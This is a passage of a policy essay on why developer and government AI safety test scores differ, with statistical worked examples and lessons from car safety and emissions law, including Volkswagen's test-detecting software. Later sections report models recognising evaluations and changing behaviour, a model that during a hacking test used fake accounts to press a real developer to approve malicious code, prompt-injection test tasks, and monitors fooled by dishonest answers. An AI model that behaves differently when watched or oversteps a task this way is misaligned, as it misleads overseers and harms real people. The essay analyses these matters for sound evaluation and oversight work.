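The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models while agencies keep the final decision. The centres don't depend on developers for money, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already pays them, so they would be more independent of the industry than of the government. Even so, someone other than the benchmark's designers would see the 50 exercises. An extra assessor would add time and expense, which the federation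 considers manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff. It might still be hard to fit another review into 30 days.

The same criticism applies to most of the alternatives. An IVO proposes its own benchmarks and judges developers by them, although the Under Secretary must approve the plan and can consult expert panels. Under California's current law, the developer sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed.

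*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes the clearest separation of roles. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Separate examiners would work inside the companies, as examiners already do at large banks and nuclear plants. The disadvantage is that a mistake in a common standard affects everyone at once. If several IVOs use different benchmarks, a bug in one benchmark is more likely to show up as a strange result.

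### Whether the methods exist

In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a federal blueprint published by OpenAI and found that its main requirements, including third-party audits, relied on methods "that do not yet exist". It said the blueprint lists obligations that actually have to be met in sequence, without stating what must be in place first. The criticism applies at least as well to the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also concedes in its framework that no mature field of independent evaluators exists yet.

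How serious this is depends on the evaluator's task. Methods exist for repeating the virology test, and the evaluator needs only the record, the right version of the model and perhaps $1,000 of computing. But an IVO also has to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose it values the benefits at $20 billion a year and the damage from a catastrophe at $1 trillion. The model then passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent a year. Many people would be alarmed that a 1.9 percent yearly chance counts as acceptable. Evaluators also can't convert a virology score into that probability, and two competent evaluators' estimates of it could easily differ by a factor of ten.

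The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem because no developer has to hire an IVO until the Under Secretary has licensed one with room for clients. If nobody has adequate methods, the Under Secretary should refuse every application, and the duty to hire one never starts. The more likely danger is that officials under pressure to start the system will approve weak plans. The Foundation for American Innovation is optimistic that private experts can adapt as AI changes, and the prospect of paying customers might well speed up the work. The bill would also have Congress's auditors report every year on how many IVOs there are and whether they can meet demand.

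ARI would instead have the government test first, gradually hand the work to approved private evaluators if a healthy market develops, and keep the power to step in when those evaluators fail. This order seems better for weapons-related tests. As OpenAI itself points out, the government has classified intelligence, expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing that no company can match. The order also suits the current state of testing methods, because an agency can repeat a test and report the score without certifying that a model is safe on balance. Funding is the difficulty. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets, and that it is unclear what resources agencies will have even to build the benchmark.

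## Why developer and government results differ

An agency that repeats a developer's safety test will rarely get exactly the same score. The scores may differ by chance. The testers may also have used different tasks, different versions of the model or its safeguards, or different scoring methods. One of them may have put more effort into elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability). The model may also have behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested. Disagreements often have several of these causes, and a better test record would remove only some of them.

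### Chance

Suppose a model can solve a fraction p of a large pool of tasks. A tester who draws n of those tasks at random will get a score near p, but seldom exactly p. The standard error measures how far off the score typically is:

√(p(1−p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so testers use the score in its place. About 95 percent of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate. For the difference between two independent scores, the standard error is:

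√(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

In an invented example, a developer promises stronger safeguards if its model solves more than 20 percent of a pool of hacking tasks. The developer draws 200 tasks and the government draws another 200.

| | Tasks solved | Result | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30 of 200 | 15% | 2.5 points | 10 to 20 |
| Government | 46 of 200 | 23% | 3.0 points | 17 to 29 |
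| Difference | 16 | 8 points | 3.9 points | 0.4 to 15.6 |

The difference is about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 25, so it is reasonable to look for another cause. But the government's interval includes the 20 percent threshold, so its result doesn't establish that the model is over it. If both testers followed the same procedure, they could pool their results. The model would then have solved 76 of 400 tasks, or 19 percent, just under the threshold.

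Now suppose the true rate is 18 percent, which is below the threshold. On 200 tasks the model will solve 36 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4. To score above 20 percent it must solve at least 41, which happens about 20 percent of the time. There is therefore about a 16 percent chance (0.2 × 0.8) that only the government's score is above the threshold, and the same chance that only the developer's is. The two testers would end up on different sides of the threshold almost a third of the time, even if neither made a mistake.

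This is mainly a problem for models near the threshold. If the true rate were 10 percent, either tester would be very unlikely to score above 20 percent. Adding tasks also helps, but a tester needs four times as many to halve the standard error. A tester would need about 1,400 tasks to get an interval of 2 percentage points either side of 18 percent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to work out in advance how large a difference their test could detect, and to weigh this against the cost.

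The calculation changes if both testers use the same 200 tasks, because neither can then draw an easier set than the other. They can compare the results task by task and ignore the tasks on which they agree. If b is the number of tasks solved only in the government's run and c the number solved only in the developer's, the standard error of the difference is:

√(b + c − (b−c)²/n) / n

Suppose the model solved 28 tasks in both runs, 18 only in the government's and 2 only in the developer's. The scores are still 15 and 23 percent, but the standard error of the difference falls from 3.9 points to 2.2, so the difference is now 3.7 standard errors. If each of the 20 tasks solved in only one run were equally likely to have been solved in either, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,500 tries, so something other than chance almost certainly contributed to the difference.

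Sharing tasks also makes false alarms rarer if the model is consistent. Suppose it always solves 24 of the tasks, never solves 152 and has an even chance on each of the other 24. Its average is still 18 percent, but the chance that only the government's score is above the threshold drops from one in six to about one in 32. If the model had an 18 percent chance on every task, sharing them would make no difference.

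The disadvantage is that an unrepresentative set of tasks skews both testers' results. If the 200 tasks happen to be unusually hard for the model, both scores will be too low, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should.

No test record can remove chance, but one that includes repeated runs and the result for each task lets outsiders measure it.

### Different tasks

In the best-known public discrepancy of this kind, the outside tester was a private research institute, Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch had created. Epoch's own result, dated 18 April 2025 in *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025), was about 10 percent (Gülen, 2025).

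Epoch suggested one possible explanation, that the two had used different problems. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch contrasted a November 2024 set of 180 problems with its own later set of 290. With those numbers, the standard errors are about 3.2 and 1.8 points, so the 15-point difference is roughly four standard errors, too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

The different problems probably don't fully explain the difference either. If the larger set included all 180 of the earlier problems, a model that solved 45 of those (25 percent) and none of the 110 new ones would still score 15.5 percent on the larger set. Even this extreme case would leave about 5 points of the difference unexplained.

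A third evaluator could not simply have rerun the test to settle the matter. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. OpenAI had the questions and answers, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was finalising, for which it would get only the questions.

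Outsiders worried that OpenAI's access to the test could have inflated its model's score, if the model had trained on the answers. But on a test of dangerous abilities, a developer usually wants a low score, so a government should worry more that the developer has picked tasks its model is bad at.

The language of the tasks also affects results. In late 2024 the US, UK and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B in a pilot exercise (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The US institute tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. A developer that tests in English and a government that tests in its national language could therefore get quite different scores from equivalent questions.

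Testers sometimes alter a published test, as OpenAI did with the one on laboratory protocols. In the network's third joint exercise, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (*International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026) tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. They took most tasks from public collections but rewrote some so that the model had to act instead of giving advice. In some collections, a language model simulated the agent's tools, and its replies varied from run to run. The researchers replaced it with hand-written tools so that the agents faced the same conditions in every language.

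A complete record removes such accidental differences, as long as the government can read and use the tasks. It doesn't help when officials deliberately use their own tasks. They may have good reasons to, such as checking whether a model with a low score also scores low on tasks the developer didn't choose.

### Different elicitation

The 2024 pilot shows how much elicitation can matter even when the model and questions are the same. One test measured reading comprehension and included questions the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gives. The other test, GSM8K, contains school mathematics problems.

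| Institute | How it prompted the model for reading | Reading (F1) | Mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 |
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 94.8 ± 0.6 |
| US | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |

The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), spent extra time improving its reading prompts. Its score was 9.4 points higher than the British institute's, a difference many times larger than the margins of error. If a rule had set a threshold of 80, only the American result would have exceeded it.

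The three institutes were deliberately exploring how different prompts would affect the results, and none had made a mistake. They discussed reporting a range of scores from several approaches instead of one number. A range is more informative, but a rule with a single threshold must still specify which end of the range counts.

Computing budget is another part of elicitation, and it probably contributed to the o3 discrepancy. Gülen reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the score above 25 percent came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model could do a lot of computing before it answered. OpenAI had also published a lower score that matched Epoch's. Both of OpenAI's scores could therefore be accurate, and the size of the discrepancy depends on which one counts as the developer's result.

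In the invented hacking test, a little extra effort could raise the result from 15 percent to 23. If both testers used the same tasks and the government allowed a second attempt, the model would need to succeed on only 16 of the 170 tasks it failed the first time.

The International Network's 2026 guidance advises evaluators to mark answers in the same way whenever they want to compare them. But it says they may need different prompts for different models to find the most each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. The guidance also warns that evaluators can tune their prompts so closely to one test that the score overstates the model's general ability.

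A government might re-test a model to check the developer's record or to find out whether the model is dangerous. It should copy the developer's prompts, tools and number of attempts in the first case, and try to improve on them in the second. A good record makes the first kind of re-test possible and removes accidental differences in elicitation. It can't make the results of the second kind match the developer's, and it shouldn't, because a government that copied a weak test exactly would repeat its weaknesses.

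### A different model version or safeguard setting

Epoch may also have tested a different o3 from the one OpenAI described in December. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a pre-release version, called the public o3 "a different model" that OpenAI had tuned for chat and product use, according to BusinessGhana. The foundation also said that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public model more for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ.

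Here the released model seems to have been weaker than the version in the announcement. For a safety test this difference would be harmless, although customers might still feel misled. It would be more serious if the released model were more capable than the one tested. For example, a developer could test a model in March, improve it in April and release it in May with a score that was accurate only for the March version.

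Safeguard settings can also change results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release. A tester with an ordinary customer account on a general-release model would probably get a lower score. Both scores would be valid, because UK AISI's better indicates what a thief could do with the model and the other better indicates what a customer could do.

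A good record would quickly show that the developer and the government tested different versions, but the government can remove this mismatch only if it can get the version the developer tested.

### Different scoring

In the 2024 pilot, the American and Singaporean institutes gave the model the same eight worked examples for GSM8K, a mathematics test, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the difference was nearly seven standard errors. The three institutes in the pilot shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Once they had removed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, 0.2 points below the American score.

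The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, or about two standard errors. The gap may be due to chance, or to the British team using different worked examples.

The software error was fairly easy to find because the institutes were cooperating. Their experts met weekly, the questions were public and anyone could download the model. A developer and a regulator in a dispute would have less goodwill and would probably keep more information secret.

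Testers sometimes disagree about what should count as a failure. Seah and colleagues gave agents harmless tasks in which a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it didn't follow the instruction but failed if it refused the whole task, even though refusing caused no harm. An agent that refused everything would therefore pass all the openly malicious tasks and fail all of these. A tester who counted only actual harm would give the same agent a perfect score on both kinds of task.

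Their exercise also measured how often AI judges disagreed with human ones. It used two AI judges because using only one in the previous round had given too little to compare. The researchers counted a disagreement only when one judge passed an answer that the other failed. If a human thought an agent had partly completed a fraud and the AI judge thought it had fully completed it, both verdicts were "fail" and counted as agreement. The human judges could also see the AI verdicts while grading, which may have made them agree more often.

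Attempts to break a model's safeguards are particularly hard to score. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research by Chouldechova and others, which found that "measurement choices, not attack quality, often drive the reported differences" between success rates. They also cite a study by Panfilov and others in which models' dishonest answers to harmful requests fooled every automatic output monitor the researchers tried. If a model gives false instructions for making a weapon, an automatic grader may record a successful attack even though a chemist would see that the instructions don't work.

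A good record probably helps more with scoring differences than with the other five causes. If the developer has kept every answer, the government can score the answers again under its own rules without access to the model. In the 15 and 23 percent example, a single marker could score all 400 answers to show how much of the difference remains.

### Turning figures into a verdict

The last step in scoring is deciding whether the figures show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disagreed about this step in 2026 even though their figures were almost the same.

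Anthropic's August risk report included an estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

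METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR worked from Anthropic's data and from interviews with its staff between 12 August and 29 October. It did no re-testing and didn't ask to use the unreleased models. It also made its own estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving in October compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. In its main analysis, which used an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tasks were,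 the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

With that much uncertainty, a firm claim that the estimate is above or below two is hard to defend. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who can study only released models would therefore tend to get a lower figure, even if they used the same method.

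People can also mean different things by a speed-up. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that researchers who can set up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run. METR's review of Anthropic's February report had already cited research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

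A fuller public record would have removed much of this disagreement with little downside. If Anthropic had published its central estimate and its doubts about that estimate, readers could have seen how close the figure was to two. But they would still have had trouble judging METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have produced agreement.

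### A model that recognises a test

The last cause is how the model responds to the testers' choices. If it detects that it is being tested, it may behave more cautiously, perform below its ability or take risks it would otherwise avoid.

Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts from its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI judge found that in 43 percent of the transcripts, the model had privately treated the situation as a test and this had affected a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour was, or even of whether it made the model behave better or worse.

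The effect could easily be large enough to matter. Suppose a model solves 23 percent of hacking tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and 5 percent when it does. The model will score 23 percent on a government test so realistic that it never becomes suspicious, but about 15 percent on the developer's test if it becomes suspicious in 44 percent of the runs. The scores could differ this much even if both testers used equally difficult tasks, the same settings and the same marking rules.

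If the model is equally suspicious that it is being tested in the developer's and the government's evaluations, the two scores will agree, but both may be wrong. A government therefore can't treat matching scores as evidence that the model behaves the same way outside tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

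The British hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 shows that suspicion doesn't always make a model more careful. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

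In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations for UK AISI. They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Other companies' models gave similar results, but the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This weakens an objection a developer could raise, that such a result exaggerates the danger because the model attacked only people it believed were imaginary. It doesn't settle what the model believed, because a model's answer to a direct question might not match what it assumed while working on the task. But in the original incident the people were real, and a mistaken belief would not have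 protected them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they were better at noticing tests. More tests of the same kind can't easily settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour in a test and differ on what the model will do outside one. To separate them, testers would have to change how strongly the model suspects it is being tested while keeping the task the same, for instance by removing details that make a scenario look artificial.

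This incident is also a reason to be careful about repeating a test exactly. UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests, and nobody should turn it back on just to match the original procedure. The number of runs can also affect the result. If each run had a 9 in 43 chance of going wrong, a developer that ran the test only ten times would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing no problem.

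A model can still recognise a test when testers keep better records, but full logs help them find cases where the model wrote down its suspicion. Tools that read the model's internal activity may catch some of the others. Written reasoning may become less useful for this, however. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If developers and governments both reported how often the model was suspicious, they could at least check whether the lower score came from the more suspicious runs.

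### Finding the cause of a particular difference

Testers who want to know why their scores differ can change one thing at a time, starting with whatever is cheapest. For the invented hacking test, they would first confirm that both had used the same weights and safeguard settings, and then have the same marker score all 400 answers. If the scores were still 15 and 23 percent, they could try each tester's set-up on the other's tasks. A set-up here means the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. The results might look like this:

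| | Developer's 200 tasks | Government's 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's set-up | 15% | 16% |
| Government's set-up | 22% | 23% |

Changing the tasks shifts the score by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Changing the set-up shifts it by 7 points on both sets of tasks, so elicitation is the likely cause. If the scores had instead been 15 and 23 percent in both rows, the tasks would be the cause. If the government repeated its original test and got 16 percent, chance would become a much more likely explanation.

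The government could run all four combinations of set-up and tasks itself if it had the model and the developer's full record. This matters when its tasks are secret, as with the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, because officials could try the developer's set-up on those tasks without showing them to the company. Without the record, officials would have to guess at the set-up or give the company the tasks.

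The institutes in the 2024 pilot also discussed registering their methods before testing and agreeing on how to report negative results. This would make it harder for either side to choose a convenient explanation afterwards. For example, a developer that had agreed to ten attempts per task could not later dismiss a high score by saying ten was too many.

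## How vehicle and emissions law handles conflicting test results

Carmakers and American regulators have argued over conflicting test results since at least the early 1970s. Their disputes have produced fairly detailed rules on when a failed re-test means that a company has broken the law.

Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* section, a car manufacturer must itself certify to the dealer that each vehicle meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has some models tested after they go on sale and can seek a recall if one fails. For pollution, a manufacturer must get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling a car, though the manufacturer still supplies much of the test data.

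### What makes a test objective

A company can honestly certify its own cars only if it can predict the government's test results. The U.S. Code's *Standards* section therefore requires every vehicle safety standard to "be stated in objective terms".

In 1972, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit had to decide what those words meant. Chrysler, Ford and other carmakers had challenged Standard 208, which would in practice have required airbags. One of its tests crashed a car into a fixed barrier at 30 miles an hour and measured the forces on dummies in the seats. Peck (1972), in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, held that an objective test must be able to give identical results under identical conditions. It must also use a rational procedure that gives a decisive answer, and that answer must come from instrument readings rather than people's opinions.

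The dummy did not meet this standard. Its specifications allowed a neck that was very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, and the neck affected the forces on the head. Two dummies that met the specifications could record quite different forces on the chest, so the same car might pass with one and fail with the other. The engineering subcommittee responsible for the specifications had warned that they could serve only as a guide.

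NHTSA knew about the problem and had promised carmakers that if they tested properly with a permitted dummy and passed, it would not rely on its own failing result, provided that differences between the dummies explained the conflict. Peck called this promise "illusory" because it left officials to make as many as three subjective judgements, including whether the dummies really were the cause. The court held that the government could make carmakers invent a new safety device but not the instrument for judging it. It struck out the dummy specification and delayed the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after NHTSA had written a better specification.

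Judge William Miller dissented from this part of the ruling. He thought "objective" should mean measurable, and that the agency could require the industry to help refine the test. He also thought the majority's definition was too broad even for cars. Standard 208 also had a rollover test, in which no part of the dummy could end up outside the car. Anyone can see whether an arm is sticking out of a window, but that is an observation, not an instrument reading.

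Miller mainly objected that the court was indefinitely postponing a device that could save lives. Such delay is a real drawback of demanding a perfect test first. The majority answered that NHTSA could have solved the problem itself by specifying the dummy down to the blueprints. That answer is convincing for a dummy, but it would be much less convincing for a test that nobody yet knows how to specify.

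The court also left open whether the dummy was a good predictor of human injury, which is a separate question from repeatability.

### The seat-belt test with a missing instruction

Chrysler was back in court in the 1990s over seat belt anchors that had passed its own test but failed the government's. Under Standard 210, the anchors, which attach the belt to the car, must withstand a pull that rises to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds and then hold for another ten. The tester applies the force through a metal block shaped roughly like a human pelvis. The standard did not specify where on the seat the block should go.

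Chrysler tested its 1995 Cirrus and Stratus design with the block against the seat back, and the anchors passed. A laboratory working for NHTSA then tested a Cirrus with the block further forward, by about 4 inches according to a Chrysler letter published by NHTSA. One rear anchor gave way after about 24 seconds at 2,829 pounds, 6 percent short of the required force (Edwards 1998, *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation*). Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward and got a similar result. So neither side's measurement was wrong. Both agreed that the block's position had caused the difference, but they disagreed about which position counted.

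NHTSA pointed to a 1991 notice in which it had written that when a standard leaves a test condition open, a car should presumably pass at every setting, since a belt could be at any adjustment in a real crash. That is a sensible safety argument, but the notice didn't mention the block, NHTSA's own diagram showed it against the seat back, and the agency had run tests with it there. The position NHTSA now defended came partly from a different standard, which its laboratory hadn't fully followed either. Edwards wrote that Chrysler might have satisfied the agency "with the aid of a psychic", but that the law did not require that much.

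The appeals court overturned the recall of about 91,000 cars. It held that a company can't be out of compliance with a standard if the agency never gave fair notice of what the standard required. NHTSA had argued that a recall doesn't require such notice because it isn't a punishment. The court disagreed because a recall costs a company money, just as a fine does.

The case also involved reasonable care. The U.S. Code makes an exception for a person who had no reason to know, despite exercising reasonable care, that a vehicle did not comply. Similarly, a company may not certify a car if reasonable care would have given it reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading. A failed government test therefore doesn't prove a violation by itself, because it also matters what a careful company would have known when it certified the car. It isn't entirely clear who has to prove this,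 since the statute refers to a person "establishing" that they had no reason to know, while the appeals court described it as something NHTSA must show.

The trial court found that Chrysler had taken reasonable care and had not broken the law, but ordered the recall anyway. The appeals court rejected that outcome because Chrysler had lacked notice. Where the standard is clear, a court can probably still make a blameless company fix its product. This approach is attractive because a weak anchor needs fixing whether or not anyone is at fault.

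NHTSA can also seek a recall over a safety defect, even if a car meets every standard, but it never claimed that these cars had one. The court limited its ruling to cases without such a claim, so unclear test instructions would not necessarily protect a company whose product was dangerous.

### Hyundai and Kia's favourable choices

The Hyundai and Kia case began with the measurement of road load, the total of the forces that slow a moving car, such as wind resistance and friction. To measure it, a driver takes the car up to speed on a track, puts it in neutral and records how quickly it slows. The laboratory then sets its rollers to imitate that resistance while it measures fuel use and emissions. If the road load figure is too low, the car meets less resistance in the laboratory than on the road, and every later result looks better than it should.

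In 2012 the EPA repeated this coasting test on cars from many manufacturers. According to the EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014), several Hyundai and Kia models had more resistance than the companies had reported, in some cases a lot more. The companies had tested at temperatures at which their cars coasted further, had prepared the tyres for the best results, and had sometimes relied mainly on runs with a tailwind. They had also picked favourable results from many tests instead of averaging them.

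That last choice can produce a sizeable error even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose a company does 20 runs whose results typically vary by 3 percent around the true value. If it reports the average of the best five, its figure will be about 3.6 percent too good. An AI developer that reports only the lowest of 20 scores creates the same problem.

Hyundai and Kia had overstated fuel economy by one to six miles per gallon (Justice Department, *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*). In 2012 they blamed "procedural errors" at their joint testing operation in Korea (The Christian Science Monitor, *Hyundai, Kia overstated mileage, EPA finds*). By the November 2014 settlement, Hyundai was attributing the figures to honest mistakes in interpreting complex test rules, and neither company admitted liability (Fox Business, *Hyundai and Kia to pay US $100M to end probe*).

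Hyundai and Kia paid a $100 million penalty, then the largest under the Clean Air Act, or about $85 for each of the nearly 1.2 million cars. They also gave up emissions credits worth over $200 million, which they had earned by understating their cars' greenhouse gas emissions by 4.75 million tonnes. Until they had reformed their testing, they had to have their cars audited by a separate team in the United States that could not see the original test data. This last condition adds little cost and keeps the auditors from steering their results towards the expected answer.

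An EPA certificate covers only cars that match the company's application in all material respects, and the application must describe road load. Cars with more resistance than the application stated had no valid certificate, so the government could treat every sale as a violation without proving that anyone had cheated. The discrepancy mattered legally because it showed that a specific written statement about the cars was untrue.

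Other companies have made errors of similar size. EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates* lists the corrections, including these:

| Car | Highway miles per gallon, before and after | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Kia Soul Eco 2.0 (2013) | 35 to 29 | EPA audit |
| Lincoln MKZ Hybrid (2013 and 2014) | 45 to 37 | Ford reported it |
| Mini Cooper S, manual (2014) | 38 to 34 | EPA audit |
| Mercedes C300 4-matic PZEV (2013 and 2014) | 29 to 28 | EPA audit |
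| Audi A8L 6.3 (2013) | 21 to 20 | EPA and California investigation of Volkswagen |

The Lincoln's error was larger than the Kia's, but for Ford, BMW and Mercedes the EPA describes only new tests and new labels. It's hard to be sure why the outcomes differed. Ford had come forward itself, which presumably helped. The government had also accused Hyundai and Kia of a series of choices that all made their cars look better, whereas random mistakes would be expected to make some cars look worse than they are.

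The Mini case also involved a tolerance. The EPA acted because the car's road load differed from BMW's figure by more than the agency's "audit criteria" allowed, which implies that it would have accepted a smaller difference. BMW and the EPA then both retested the affected models using the audited road load. The cars still met the emissions standards, so the conclusion that they were clean enough to sell was right even though the original result was wrong.

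### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Repeating the official test would never have caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions. Its engineers had realised that they couldn't build a diesel engine that met American limits on nitrogen oxides and would also sell, so they wrote software that recognised the published sequence of speeds in the government's laboratory test. The car ran its pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. For the larger 3.0-litre engines, EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions at up to nine times the limit. About 590,000 cars had the software.

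Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road and published their results in 2014. California's regulator and the EPA then asked Volkswagen to explain it. For more than 18 months, the company supplied test results, data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical problems. It also issued a software update that was supposed to reduce emissions but actually helped the cars detect tests more reliably, partly by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.

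The regulators looked for ordinary causes of the difference before assuming bad faith, as careful testers should, and Volkswagen took advantage of that. A system that gives companies the benefit of the doubt over conflicting results therefore needs a heavy penalty for lying about the cause.

The EPA could also put more immediate pressure on the company by withholding certificates for new cars. Breyer (2017), in *State of Wyoming v. Volkswagen Group of America Inc et al*, recounts that Volkswagen finally admitted to the software in September 2015, when it risked not getting certificates for some of its 2016 diesels. An agency that could only test cars already on sale would have had less leverage.

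Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The $4.3 billion total is about $7,300 per car, more than 80 times the per-car penalty for Hyundai and Kia. Earlier settlements over the cars and the environmental damage totaled $15.7 billion.

The law's ban on "defeat devices" closely fitted the Volkswagen case. Breyer explains that these are controls that make a car's emission system less effective in conditions a driver would normally meet. There are limited exceptions, for example to protect the engine. A manufacturer must also list every control that switches the emission system up or down, justify each one and explain why it isn't a defeat device. Volkswagen left its software off the list. Regulators therefore had grounds to act against the hidden software as well as the pollution.

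This matters most when the measured difference is small. While investigating the diesels, regulators found that some of the group's petrol cars had software that made the gearbox shift differently during the test. The Audi in the table lost only one mile per gallon when the EPA corrected its label, which would look like a trivial error from the numbers alone.

### Europe's conformity factor

The European Union started to require on-road emissions tests for new car models in 2017, making it harder for software to recognise a test. But traffic, weather and hills vary, and the portable equipment used on the road is less accurate than laboratory equipment. The European Commission therefore wrote an allowance into the rules, called a conformity factor. The highest passing result is the legal limit multiplied by this factor.

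The limit for nitrogen oxides from a diesel car was 80 milligrams per kilometre. In 2016 the Commission set two factors by which this limit would be multiplied for road tests. A temporary factor of 2.1 raised the road-test limit to 168 milligrams, and a later factor of 1.5 lowered it to 120. The extra 0.5 in the second factor allowed for the uncertainty of the portable equipment, and the Commission has since reduced it. The temporary factor was higher because it also gave manufacturers time to adapt.

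Paris, Brussels and Madrid took the Commission to court, arguing that it had in effect raised a limit that only the EU's legislators could change. The EU's General Court agreed in 2018. In 2022 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside because the cities were not entitled to bring the case, so the courts never settled whether the factors were lawful.

Both sides had a reasonable point. Without an allowance for measurement error, a car that truly emits 80 milligrams could fail because the equipment read slightly high. But with a factor of 1.5, a car that truly emits 110 will usually pass, so a manufacturer can design its cars to emit that much. The 2.1 factor was harder to defend as a tolerance because it combined measurement error with extra time for the industry. If the Commission had stated the two separately, people could have argued about the measurement error as a technical question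 and the extra time as a political one.

### What AI testing lacks

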